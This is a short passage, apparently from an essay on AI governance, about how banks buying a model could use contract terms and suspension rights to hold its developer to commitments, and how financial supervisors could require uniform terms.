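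Even a verified breach might have few consequences. Damages would normally compensate the buyer only for its own losses, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe. The most useful remedy would be a right to suspend the contract before anyone was harmed, but a bank that relied on the model for fraud detection might hesitate to exercise that right. Financial supervisors could strengthen the threat of suspension, and stop banks from leaving the burden to one another, by requiring every bank they oversee to include the same terms. A developer that valued freedom in its own research more than sales to banks could still refuse the terms and give up those sales.
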